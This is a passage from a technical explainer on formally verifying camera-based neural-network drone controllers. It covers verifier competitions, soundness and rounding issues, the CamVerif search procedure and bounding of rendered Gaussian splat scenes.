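In an interval image, by contrast, some pixels have a single value and others range over all 256 shades. The ranges are not centred on a photograph with a correct answer, and a set of outputs that includes both "left" and "straight" may be safe. Wide ranges can make verification harder because they leave the signs of more neurons uncertain. But pixels with a single value add no uncertainty, and in the first layers each pixel with a wide range affects only the filters that overlap it.

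### What network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The competition grew from eight teams and 16 regular groups of tasks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 regular groups in July 2026.

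Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks (94 percent). Vibecheck, a new tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came a close second with 3,108. PyRAT was third with 2,679. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound.

The competition also gives an idea of how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, uses the same library of linear bounds as alpha-beta-CROWN but never splits into cases. It proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap somewhat overstates branching's contribution, because the creators of several task groups had removed tasks that plain bounds could settle.

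The next table gives the results of alpha-beta-CROWN on some of the groups.

| Group | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
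| TinyImageNet, larger photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The drone's 7,203 inputs are well within this range. But a network's size is a poor guide to how difficult a task is. VGGNet-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet alpha-beta-CROWN settled all the VGGNet-16 tasks, some of which let only a single pixel vary. Vision transformers use attention, which involves more complicated functions than ReLU.

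MetaRoom comes closest to the drone's problem. It moves or turns a virtual camera slightly in a detailed 3D model of a room, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which amounts to an interval image, and asks whether the network would still recognise the object. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 tasks. However, the camera movements are tiny, for example up to 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees, while the drone's starting cube is a centimetre wide. The results show that the tools can handle this kind of input, but not that they would do as well with much wider ranges.

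A complete verifier may still not finish in practice. For one new group, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University first ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 tasks, using networks trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, 2,994 tasks remained unsettled, including 14 percent of those for one of the six networks.

### Bugs in the verifiers

CamVerif's soundness theorem assumes that alpha-beta-CROWN is sound. If alpha-beta-CROWN wrongly reports that "left" is possible, the search follows an unnecessary region, but if it wrongly rules out "left", the search skips every flight that turns left there, so a final verdict of "safe" may be false.

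In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample (an input that violates the property). Agate had 955 such answers, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, Alpha-beta-CROWN one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT none. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false.

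Alpha-beta-CROWN made its single error on SoundnessBench, a group of tasks that the tool's own developers designed to expose mistakes. In some of the networks, they hid counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. A tool that claims to have proved the property in such a case must be wrong. Another group of tasks consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks, so the organisers can check every verdict.

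Most tasks have no known answer, and the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so some results are hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the next best tool reported 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT settled only 49 of 200 tasks. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The transformer tasks' creators removed nearly all those with counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not reveal unsound tools.

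In the long term, the organisers want a verifier to supply a proof whenever it claims that no counterexample exists, so that another program can check the claim. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, so a bug in the verifier's search would no longer lead to a false verdict.

### Rounding errors

Even a program without bugs can be unsound because of rounding. Most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but computers usually store only about seven or sixteen significant digits. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network when it runs. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot likewise describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their implementations.

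Rounding in the verifier might turn a true upper limit of 1.2000001 into 1.1999999, just below the score for "straight". The verifier can prevent this by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down, or by calculating with exact fractions, which is much slower. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Alpha-beta-CROWN can use 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which makes rounding errors far smaller but does not eliminate them.

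For the network itself, Murray tested whether rounding could invalidate the results of a formally verified tool that does its own calculations exactly. The tool uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the network's scores can change for a given change in the input. It certifies an image if the winning score's lead is too large for any allowed change to overturn. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image networks, but only for changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. At the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from real test images found none.

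Murray then altered one of the networks, which recognises handwritten digits, by adding a million to each value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses small digits that matter. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered network that classifies small colour photographs, 7.9 percent of the certificates were false. A supplier could build such a network deliberately, though an engineer is unlikely to do so by accident.

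To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it can move the network's scores for any allowed input and requires a correspondingly larger lead. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not. The program certified fewer images than the exact-arithmetic tool, but only slightly fewer on most of the networks. It handles only fully connected layers, so it would have to be extended to cover the drone's convolutional network. The same idea would work for the question about "left". The verifier would rule out that command only if its score always trailed the winning score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

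AirVerif avoids rounding problems in the network by running the drone's own software. Using interval images loses that advantage, because bound propagation works on a mathematical description of the network. Verifying the program code directly would restore it, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines whether general software verifiers can do this. It gives the example of SoftSign, a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Only an analysis of the actual code would detect such a decrease, but software verifiers do not yet scale well to large networks.

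## Separating real collisions from false alarms

The verifier uses interval images and network bounds to list the possible commands for a region. The network may never output some of these commands for a real camera image. CheckSafetyII, the search procedure that Habeeb and colleagues published in 2024, follows every listed command and checks for this error only when a region runs into an obstacle.

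### A tree of regions

The procedure keeps its regions in a search tree. The initial region is the root, and each branch stands for one command that the network might give. The search repeats these steps:

1. Choose a region *M* at the end of a branch that does not lie completely in the target region. If there is none, return "safe".
2. Compute the interval image for *M*, and use alpha-beta-CROWN to find the possible commands.
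3. For each possible command, move the whole of *M* and add the post region *N* to the tree.
4. Test the swept volume between *M* and each new *N* against every triangle in the scene.
5. If a swept volume touches a triangle, find the part of *N* that drones reach by flying through that triangle, and pass this part to a second procedure, CheckReach. If CheckReach confirms the collision, return "unsafe".

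Step 3 moves the whole region even if the network outputs the command in only one corner of it, so every region in the search tree is a shifted copy of the starting cube. In the earlier example, where the network outputs "right" in three quarters of a square starting face and "straight" in the fourth, CheckSafetyII moves the whole square both ways. This over-approximation is coarser than that of AirVerif, which moves only the hull of each group.

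In step 5, the procedure sweeps the triangle forward over one sampling period and keeps the part of *N* that the swept triangle covers. This also catches collisions in the middle of a cycle, which AirVerif's printed pseudocode would miss.

As printed, the procedure has a small flaw at the target plane. When a region lies partly in the target, the procedure keeps moving all of it, including the part that has already arrived. If that part then hits a tree behind the plane, the procedure returns "unsafe", although the flight is safe by definition. The flaw cannot produce a false "safe" verdict, and AirVerif avoids it by cutting off whatever has reached the target.

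### Tracing a contact back to the start

A contact can be a false alarm only because of branching regions, where the bounds leave two or three possible commands. If the bounds leave only one, the network gives that command throughout the region, so every position in it moves along the same path.

CheckReach therefore jumps back from one branching region to the one before it:

1. If no region on the path branches, accept the collision as real.
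2. Otherwise, go back to the last branching region before the contact and subtract all the moves made since then. This gives the positions in that region from which the drone would hit the triangle if it followed the path.
3. Compute an interval image for these positions alone and find the possible commands.
4. If the path's own command is the only one left, keep all the positions. Otherwise split them into pieces. Keep the pieces where the network certainly gives that command, and discard those where it certainly does not.
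5. If no piece remains, the collision is spurious. Otherwise repeat the steps for each remaining piece, starting from the branching region. The collision is real if any piece gets back to the start.

In step 3, the printed pseudocode computes the interval image for the colliding part before carrying that part back, so the image shows the view from the wrong place. The description in the text uses the carried-back positions, as the proof requires.

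Testing suspicious results this way is an older idea in software verification. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) analysed spurious counterexamples in simplified models of programs and used them to refine the models. CheckSafetyII also identifies spurious collisions, but it leaves the search tree unchanged after dismissing them, so the impossible positions stay in the region and move with it. They may touch the next triangle too, and CheckReach then has to start again. A pine tree made of hundreds of triangles could cause many false alarms over the same few positions.

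### An example with seven regions

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small search tree:

| Region | Possible commands | Next region |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the initial region | straight | R2 |
| R2 | straight | R3 |
| R3 | left, right | R5 (left), R4 (right) |
| R4 | not yet examined | |
| R5 | straight | R6 |
| R6 | straight | R7 |
| R7 | not yet examined | |

The swept volume between R6 and R7 touches a triangle. The procedure marks the part of R7 that lies behind the triangle and calls CheckReach.

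R3 is the only branching region on the path to R7. To get back there, CheckReach undoes two moves straight ahead and one to the left. If the drone flies one metre per cycle, this means shifting the marked part 2.87 metres back and half a metre to the right. The result is a small set of positions inside R3.

The interval image for this set still allows both "left" and "right", so CheckReach splits the set and finds one piece from which the network can only output "left". None of the regions before R3 branch, so flights from the initial region reach every position in R3, including this piece. The flights that reach it turn left, fly straight twice and hit the triangle. The collision is real, and CheckSafetyII returns "unsafe".

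If the network had output "right" everywhere in the set, no piece would have remained. CheckReach would have dismissed the collision, and the search would have continued with R4 and R7.

CheckReach doesn't have to examine R5 and R6 again. Their interval images allowed only "straight" for the whole regions, so the same is true of any part of them. AirVerif's version has to check every cycle on the way back.

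### Splitting until the command is certain

Splitting helps because fewer pixels change within a smaller region. The interval image becomes narrower, and alpha-beta-CROWN can rule out more commands.

The function Decompose splits the set by drawing a box around it, dividing the box into *n* × *n* × *n* equal parts and discarding those that do not overlap the set. It then sorts the rest by their possible commands and divides the undecided ones again. After *k* rounds, it splits any parts still undecided into exact invariant regions, as AirVerif does. Habeeb and colleagues do not state the values of *n* and *k* they used.

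To see why the last stage is necessary, suppose the set in R3 is a cube with sides of 8 millimetres, and the network outputs "left" in the leftmost 3.3 millimetres and "right" elsewhere. With *n* = 2, the first round splits the cube into pieces that lie 0 to 4 and 4 to 8 millimetres from its left face. Decompose discards the pieces on the right. The second round settles the pieces from 0 to 2 millimetres, and the third settles those from 2 to 3. The pieces from 3 to 4 millimetres still contain the boundary, and halving them again would make the undecided layer thinner without removing it.

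After three rounds, this layer contains 64 small cubes, an eighth of the original volume, and Decompose has computed 168 interval images. These counts assume perfect bounds everywhere except at the boundary, so they would probably be higher in a real run. The invariant regions then give an exact answer for the remaining cubes. Each small cube contains few pixel boundaries, so the constraint solver's task is much easier than it would be for the whole starting cube.

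### Why the verdicts are correct

Suppose a real flight hits a tree. At every step, the interval image contains the camera's image, and alpha-beta-CROWN does not rule out the network's command. The search tree therefore contains a path with the same commands as the flight, and the collision appears as a contact on that path. CheckReach can't dismiss this contact, because it discards only pieces from which the network never gives the required command. So if the search returns "safe", no real flight hits a tree.

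For the opposite direction, CheckReach keeps a piece only if the required command is the only possible one, so every position in a kept piece leads to the triangle.

The search also terminates. As in AirVerif's searches, the tree is finite because every cycle makes at least a minimum amount of progress. Each call to CheckReach moves to an earlier branching region, and Decompose finishes because a region contains only finitely many invariant regions.

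On these grounds, Habeeb and colleagues prove that CheckSafetyII is sound and complete. The proof does not need alpha-beta-CROWN to be complete, because the last stage of Decompose still runs the actual network on actual images if alpha-beta-CROWN runs out of time and leaves too many commands on the list. But alpha-beta-CROWN must never wrongly rule out a command, the constraint solver must return an answer to every query, and the invariant regions must be correct. The last stage therefore has the same gap as the older proof when triangles extend beyond the camera's view.

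### CamVerif and AirVerif on the same scenes

Habeeb and colleagues implemented CheckSafetyII in CamVerif and compared it with AirVerif's grouped search. Both tools finished in 15 cases. These are the nine that turned out to be safe, with the number of regions in CamVerif's search tree:

| Edges | AirVerif | CamVerif | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 min 58 s | 3 min 24 s | 12 |
| 39 | 2 min 6 s | 3 h 9 min | 84 |
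| 39 | 1 min 35 s | 3 min 38 s | 12 |
| 66 | 4 min | 4 min 47 s | 12 |
| 100 | 3 min 45 s | 6 min 2 s | 12 |
| 186 | 18 min 16 s | 8 min 47 s | 12 |
| 313 | 40 min 9 s | 1 h 57 min | 548 |
| 336 | 17 min 18 s | 12 min 1 s | 12 |
| 636 | 27 min 38 s | 4 h 45 min | 145 |

In the six unsafe cases, CamVerif took between 58 and 109 seconds and AirVerif between 32 and 170.

Habeeb and colleagues report that AirVerif was significantly faster in five of the 15 cases and CamVerif in four. They call the other six comparable, meaning that the times differed by less than 20 percent. But by the same standard, the times they print show that AirVerif was faster in eight cases and CamVerif in three, and that four were comparable.

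Most of the AirVerif times also predate the comparison. Fourteen of the 15 cases appeared in the 2023 paper by Habeeb and colleagues, and 13 of their times are the same in both papers, to the second. The exception is the second scene with 39 edges, which took 3 minutes 15 seconds in the 2023 paper, so the 95 seconds in the 2024 paper is probably a misprint for 195. The distance to the target is 9.5 metres in the 2023 paper and 10.5 in the 2024 paper, so AirVerif may have had slightly shorter flights to check.

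On average, CamVerif does not improve results for small scenes. It does well when 12 regions are enough, but badly when the bounds leave extra commands possible, because the search must follow another copy of the cube to the target for each extra command. The scene that took over three hours also had three spurious collisions, and CamVerif had to split regions into 240 pieces to dismiss them. AirVerif, whose regions are more precise, took two minutes on the same scene.

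In the same 39-edge scene, the verdict depends on the starting region. The scene is safe when that region is a one-centimetre cube but unsafe when it is a three-centimetre cube with the same lower left corner. CamVerif found the collision in 63 minutes, while AirVerif hung.

### Scenes with thousands of edges

CamVerif's advantage over AirVerif is in detailed scenes. CamVerif proved all 12 of the following cases safe, while AirVerif hung in every one. "Branches removed" counts the commands that the network bounds ruled out, relative to a baseline of three commands per region.

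| Scene | Edges | Target | CamVerif | Regions | Branches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scene env8 | 786 | 10.5 m | 1 h 14 min | 153 | 126 of 459 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | 48 min | 12 | 23 of 36 |
| Street | 7,779 | 6.5 m | 3 h 5 min | 44 | 53 of 132 |
| Trees | 9,987 | 6.5 m | 39 min | 9 | 17 of 27 |
| PineTree | 11,091 | 6.5 m | 1 h 4 min | 9 | 18 of 27 |
| Warehouse 1 | 8,844 | 10.5 m | 1 h 11 min | 73 | 45 of 219 |
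| Warehouse 2 | 8,334 | 10.5 m | 9 h 53 min | 185 | 74 of 555 |
| Warehouse 3 | 23,556 | 10.5 m | 16 h 42 min | 214 | 90 of 642 |
| Warehouse 4 | 29,496 | 10.5 m | 21 h 39 min | 216 | 84 of 648 |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | 35 h 37 min | 218 | 81 of 654 |
| OSM London1 | 68,400 | 10.5 m | 82 h 25 min | 403 | 0 of 1,209 |
| OSM2 | 95,850 | 10.5 m | 76 h 25 min | 397 | 5 of 1,191 |

Mitra and colleagues write that interval images make verification substantially more scalable, and this is clearly right in terms of edges. The time per region rises from 17 seconds with 36 edges to about 12 minutes with 95,850, roughly 40 times as long for 2,700 times as many edges.

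None of these 12 runs produced any contact with a triangle, so there was nothing for CheckReach to check. Among all the runs that CamVerif finished, spurious collisions occurred only in the 39-edge scene. All seven of CamVerif's "unsafe" verdicts are for scenes with at most 313 edges, although Habeeb and colleagues write that it can also detect unsafe trajectories in scenes with tens of thousands. The experiments therefore don't show how well it finds collisions in a detailed scene.

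In five further runs, the researchers moved the target to 25.5 metres away and stopped CamVerif after 20 hours, with all five still undecided. False alarms arose in four of these runs, and CamVerif dismissed ten of them, using between 30 and 513 pieces per run. Refinement can therefore dismiss false alarms in large scenes, but it is slow.

The 20-hour limit was unrealistic for the two warehouses among the five, which had taken about 22 and 36 hours with the target at 10.5 metres. The outdoor scenes are more informative. "Trees" took 39 minutes with the target at 6.5 metres and was unfinished after 20 hours at 25.5 metres.

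Habeeb and colleagues' theorem guarantees that CamVerif will return a verdict, given enough time and a solver that always answers. For these five runs, that verdict could be "unsafe", so the theorem is weaker than their claim that, given enough time, CamVerif will prove the safety of all the scenes they considered.

The counts for the long runs are also inconsistent with those for the short ones. The short run through "PineTree" followed a single path and removed 18 branches. A longer search from the same cube has to pass through the same nine regions, so it should remove at least 18, but the paper lists only four. For "Trees", the count drops from 17 in the short run to 15 in the long one. Either the settings changed between the runs or the published table contains errors.

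### What the removed branches reveal about the network

The number of removed branches measures the precision of interval images. It also gives some idea of how much each verdict depends on the network, though this is an interpretation of the published table, not a result that Habeeb and colleagues report.

In the simplest road scene, env1, the bounds left one command in each of the 12 regions, so the network gives the same 12 commands from every position in the starting cube. The drone's possible positions therefore stay within a one-centimetre cube as it moves to the target. This result is about the behaviour of this particular network.

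In OSM London1, the bounds removed no branches, so CamVerif moved the cube left, straight and right from every region. None of the swept volumes touched a building. The "safe" verdict therefore holds for any controller that chooses among these three commands, even at random, and does not depend on what the network learned. CamVerif could have reached it without computing any images. In OSM2, the bounds removed only five of 1,191 branches, so the network can have contributed very little there too.

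The five warehouses lie in between, with 12 to 21 percent of the branches removed. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether a removed branch led to a collision or to another safe path. Running the search again with all three commands allowed everywhere would show which. This would take little computation, because it needs neither interval images nor a network verifier. Any scene that is still safe in that search is a poor test of the controller.

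The paper lists only 403 regions for OSM London1, which is puzzling. If every region has three branches and the target is 12 steps away, as in env1, the tree should have at least 265,720. CamVerif may treat regions as one when different sequences of commands lead to the same place. With steps of 0.95 metres, there are about 420 different places before the target plane, which is close to 403. The steps in London may also have been longer. Neither possibility appears in the published algorithm. If the tool left out branches for some other reason, the proof would be incomplete.

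### How far the drone flies between images

According to the table, the drone on the single path in env1 had not reached the target after 11 steps but had after 12. The target is 10.5 metres away, so the drone advanced between 0.875 and 0.955 metres per step on average.

The drone would have to fly at 95 to 104 kilometres per hour to cover that distance in the stated sampling period of about 33 milliseconds. The real drone is a Parrot Bebop 2, and IEEE Spectrum's *Parrot Drone BeBop 2 Is Like a “Flying Image Processor”* gives its top speed as 60 kilometres per hour. The experiments probably used a sampling period of nearly a second or scaled the velocities up.

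Shorter steps would require much more computation. With 33-millisecond steps at one metre per second, the path through env1 would consist of about 319 regions instead of 12. At the same 17 seconds per region, CamVerif would need an hour and a half instead of three and a half minutes, provided the bounds still left only one possible command in each region. In a scene like OSM London1, where the bounds rule out no commands, the number of places the drone can reach would grow from a few hundred to about seven million.

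## Scenes reconstructed from photographs

AirVerif and CamVerif both need a scene made of triangles, and Habeeb and colleagues drew most of theirs by hand. A hand-drawn road has no stains, fallen leaves or shadows, and a network that learned to steer from photographs may react to these. More triangles would make the scene look more like a photograph but would slow CamVerif down further.

The alternative is to build a Gaussian splat scene from photographs. The scene is made of blobs, each with a centre, an opacity between 0 and 1, a colour, and a covariance matrix that describes its size and the directions in which it stretches. A program renders the blobs from the places where the photographs were taken, compares the renders with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs until the images match closely.

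The scenes in Li and colleagues' *Abstract Rendering* range from a toy bulldozer with 56,989 blobs to an airport with 878,217. Two, a garden and a tree stump, are real places. Each blob in these scenes has one fixed colour, whereas in most splat scenes a blob's colour varies with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections.

### From blobs to a pixel

Rendering one pixel takes four steps:

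1. Express each blob's centre and shape in camera coordinates, by subtracting the camera's position and applying its rotation.
2. Project the blob onto the canvas, where it becomes a flat, oval spot with a centre *μ* and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix *Σ*. Keep its depth for later.
3. Compute the blob's effective opacity at the pixel *u*. This is *a* = *o* · exp(−½ (*u* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*u* − *μ*)), where *o* is the blob's own opacity. The value is highest at the centre of the spot and fades outwards.
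4. Blend the colours from front to back. Each blob contributes its colour times *a*, times the share of light that the blobs in front of it let through.

Suppose a brown blob on a tree trunk has an opacity of 0.9, and the pixel lies one standard deviation from the centre of the blob's spot. Its effective opacity is 0.9 · exp(−½), or about 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for the blobs behind it. If a green blob behind it has an effective opacity of 0.8 at the same pixel, green gets a weight of 0.45 · 0.8 = 0.36, and the remaining 0.09 goes to whatever lies further back.

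This smooth blending rules out invariant regions, so Li and colleagues compute an interval image, which gives limits on every pixel over a range of camera positions and directions. Their tool, AbstractSplat, works through the four steps and bounds every intermediate number above and below by linear functions of the camera's position and angles, as network verifiers do for neurons.

Projection, for example, divides by the depth *z*. If *z* is between 10 and 11 metres, the curve 1/*z* lies below the straight line through its end points and above its tangent at *z* = 10. These two lines are never more than 0.001 apart over this range, so the bounds are tight. Most of the other operations are just as easy to bound, but the inverse matrix *Σ*⁻¹ in step 3 and the depth order in step 4 are harder.

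### Bounding an inverse matrix

The standard way to invert a 2 × 2 matrix is to rearrange its entries and divide them by the determinant. For a covariance matrix with *p* and *s* on the diagonal and *r* in the other two places, the determinant is *ps* − *r*². The covariance matrix of a long, thin spot has a determinant close to zero, so a tiny uncertainty in its entries becomes a large one in the inverse. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, *p* lies between 0.3158 and 0.3196, a difference of about 1 percent, and the other entries vary even less, but the first entry of the inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9.

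AbstractSplat avoids most of the division by using a Taylor series, a sum whose terms get smaller. For ordinary numbers, 1/(1 − *d*) = 1 + *d* + *d*² + … whenever *d* is between −1 and 1. When *d* = 0.1, the first three terms approximate 1/0.9 as 1.11, and the remaining terms add up to 0.1³/0.9, or about 0.0011.

The same works for matrices. AbstractSplat picks a reference matrix *X*₀ in the middle of the possible range and inverts it once. For any other matrix *X* in the range,

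*X*⁻¹ = *X*₀⁻¹ (*I* + *D* + *D*² + …),  with *D* = −(*X* − *X*₀) *X*₀⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The tool adds up the terms to the eighth power by default, using only additions and multiplications, and widens the result by a limit on the remainder:

‖*X*₀⁻¹‖ · ‖*D*‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖*D*‖)

where *k* is the last power used and the double bars measure the size of a matrix. The series requires ‖*D*‖ to be below 1. If it is not, AbstractSplat divides the range of inputs into smaller parts.

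Li and colleagues tested this on a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries vary by up to 0.4. The gap between the upper and lower limits on the inverse was 1.22 with the standard method and 0.70 with the series. Random sampling gave a gap of 0.66. The true gap is at least that large, because samples can miss the extremes.

Even with the series, long, thin blobs made the bounds visibly too loose in the bulldozer scene. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on such blobs and got much tighter bounds. This is practical, but it means choosing the scene partly to make verification easier.

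### Which blob is in front

An ordinary renderer sorts the blobs by depth before blending them. When the depths are uncertain, the order is also uncertain, and bounding each position in the order separately can count the same blob twice.

Suppose two white blobs have effective opacities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the second is always one metre behind the first. If the camera can move by a metre in either direction, the two depth ranges overlap. A verifier that uses only these ranges must allow for either blob being in front or at the back, including the impossible case where the 0.8 blob is in both places. It calculates that the pixel's brightness is between 0.6 and 1.2, where 1 is pure white. The true value is 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9 from every camera position.

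AbstractSplat compares the depths of each pair of blobs instead of sorting the whole list. For each blob *i*, it multiplies together one factor for every other blob *j*. The factor is 1 − *aⱼ* if *j* is nearer than *i* and 1 otherwise. For exact inputs, this gives the same colour as sorting. The comparison depends on the difference between the two depths, which is always one metre in the example, so the order is certain and the limits shrink to exactly 0.9. In a test with three coloured blobs whose order was truly uncertain, the upper limit on red at one pixel fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

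For the drone in the earlier experiments, the depth order is always certain because its camera never turns, so a movement changes all depths by the same amount, as with triangles. Li and colleagues describe a tighter formula for such cases in a later version of the work, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It starts with the farthest colour and lays each nearer one over it, so that each uncertain opacity appears only once in the calculation. For five colours with uncertain opacities, it gave a range of 0.826 to 0.926, compared with 0.780 to 1.029 for the usual formula. They use it for neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, which store a scene as a neural network that returns the colour and opacity at any point. It would also suit splats seen by a camera that only changes position.

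Comparing pairs of blobs takes a lot of computation. The pine tree scene has 113,368 blobs, which makes nearly 13 billion pairs. AbstractSplat therefore divides the image into small tiles and processes the blobs in batches. In one test, larger tiles and batches cut the time from 283 to 91 seconds but raised graphics processor memory use from 2.2 to 21.5 gigabytes.

### How it compares with interval images

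Li and colleagues measure precision by the pixel gap, the straight-line distance between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour. Red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap is √3, or about 1.73, which is the distance from black to white. A pixel with this gap could have any colour.

They compared AbstractSplat with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues at 49 by 49 pixels, using the pine tree and city scenes from the 2024 paper. These are half of the eight tests in which only the camera's position varied:

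| Scene | Camera within | Time, AbstractSplat | Time, interval images | Mean gap, AbstractSplat | Mean gap, interval images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine tree | 1 cm | 125 s | 222 s | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pine tree | 2 cm | 124 s | 251 s | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| City | 1 cm | 105 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| City | 3 cm | 111 s | 29 min | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues summarise the results as a speedup of 2 to 14 times with no loss of precision. The speedup was large in the city but only about 1.3 times in a second view of the pine tree. AbstractSplat's mean gap, which measures precision, was not smaller in any of the eight tests, and it grew quickly with the range of positions. Its gap on the worst pixel of each image was smaller in seven of the eight tests.

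The two methods also bounded different scenes. AbstractSplat cannot read triangles, so Li and colleagues first rendered pictures of the triangle scenes and fitted blobs to those pictures. They call the results visually indistinguishable from the originals, but visual similarity is not enough for a proof, because a small difference in the image can change a network's command.

It is also unclear how much of the speedup comes from hardware. AbstractSplat runs on a graphics processor, but Li and colleagues do not name the model or say what machine computed the interval images. The NeurIPS version lists a "32G A100 GPU" for its own experiments, which do not include this comparison. The interval images may have been unusually slow to compute here. A single one took 26 minutes, while CamVerif took about 12 minutes per region in its two largest city scenes, including the network check. A slower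 computer, a larger range of positions or a different view of the city could explain the difference.

AbstractSplat is faster, which leaves time to split a range of positions and bound each part separately. Bounding the 3-centimetre range in the city in eight parts would take about 14 minutes at the same speed, half as long as computing one interval image. Using 27 parts, each as small as the 1-centimetre range, would take about 47 minutes, longer than the interval image.

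### Turning cameras and real places

AbstractSplat can also handle a camera that turns, which CamVerif cannot, but the bounds are loose. In the city, a turn of up to 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) gave a mean gap of 0.51, though such a turn would shift the drone camera's image by less than a tenth of a pixel.

The results for real places are also mixed. When the camera could move sideways by 5 centimetres in the garden, the mean gap was 1.10, while sampled images differed by 0.08 on average. When it could move by 2 millimetres at the tree stump, the mean gap was 0.12, compared with 0.01 in the samples. In ten of the 13 tests in this series, at least one pixel had the uninformative gap of 1.73. Li and colleagues attribute the looseness mainly to the long chains of multiplications in the blending step.

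The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives an over-approximation error of up to 3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's results. When the camera turned by 0.1 radians in front of the toy bulldozer, the mean gap for the splat scene was 0.51, compared with 0.22 from sampling.

The tool can vary the scene as well as the camera. In one experiment, Li and colleagues let two roadside trees shift by up to a metre and computed limits on all the resulting images. This could help with the warehouse, where every small rearrangement of the objects otherwise requires a new proof. But allowing more arrangements loosens the limits, which must be tight enough to determine the network's command.

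### Certifying networks on splat scenes

The NeurIPS version tests whether a network can still produce a definite answer on such bounds, which is the important question for a controller. It uses three kinds of network: a classifier that names the object in the picture, a pose estimator that calculates the camera's position relative to the object, and a detector that draws a box around it.

For the classifier, a camera circles an airplane, a car or a truck at a fixed distance and height. Li and colleagues divide the circle into 62,832 arcs, compute bounds on all the images from each arc and pass the bounds through the network. An arc is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. For the other two networks, the camera moves along a line. The pose estimator's output must be within 20 percent of the true position,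 and the detector must find the object with at least a minimum confidence.

| Network | Object | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Airplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Classifier | Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14 h 40 min |
| Classifier | Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h 3 min |
| Pose estimator | Airplane | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 h 2 min |
| Pose estimator | Truck | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5 h 11 min |
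| Detector | Airplane | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 h 2 min |
| Detector | Truck | 47.2% | 42.4% | 6 h 7 min |

The percentages are shares of the camera's path. Where the samples are correct but the proof fails, either the bounds are too loose or the samples missed an error, and the only way to tell which is to split the path further. The pose estimator did better on NeRF scenes, with 37.2 percent certified for the airplane and 70.0 percent for the truck, but the camera distances and ranges were different.

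The drone's network is also a classifier, so the same calculation could determine its possible commands, but the regions would have to be small. The car's circle has a radius of 8 metres, so each arc is 0.8 millimetres long. Dividing a one-centimetre starting cube into cubes of that width gives almost 2,000 pieces, which would take about half an hour at the car's rate of 0.84 seconds per arc. That rate is for a scene with a single object made of 34,699 blobs, and a street contains far more.

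### Where the obstacles are

A collision proof requires both a proof about the camera images and a definition of which parts of space are solid. In a triangle scene, the same triangles determine the images and the solid regions. A Gaussian blob has no surface because it fades with distance from its centre and never quite reaches zero, so someone has to decide where the obstacle ends.

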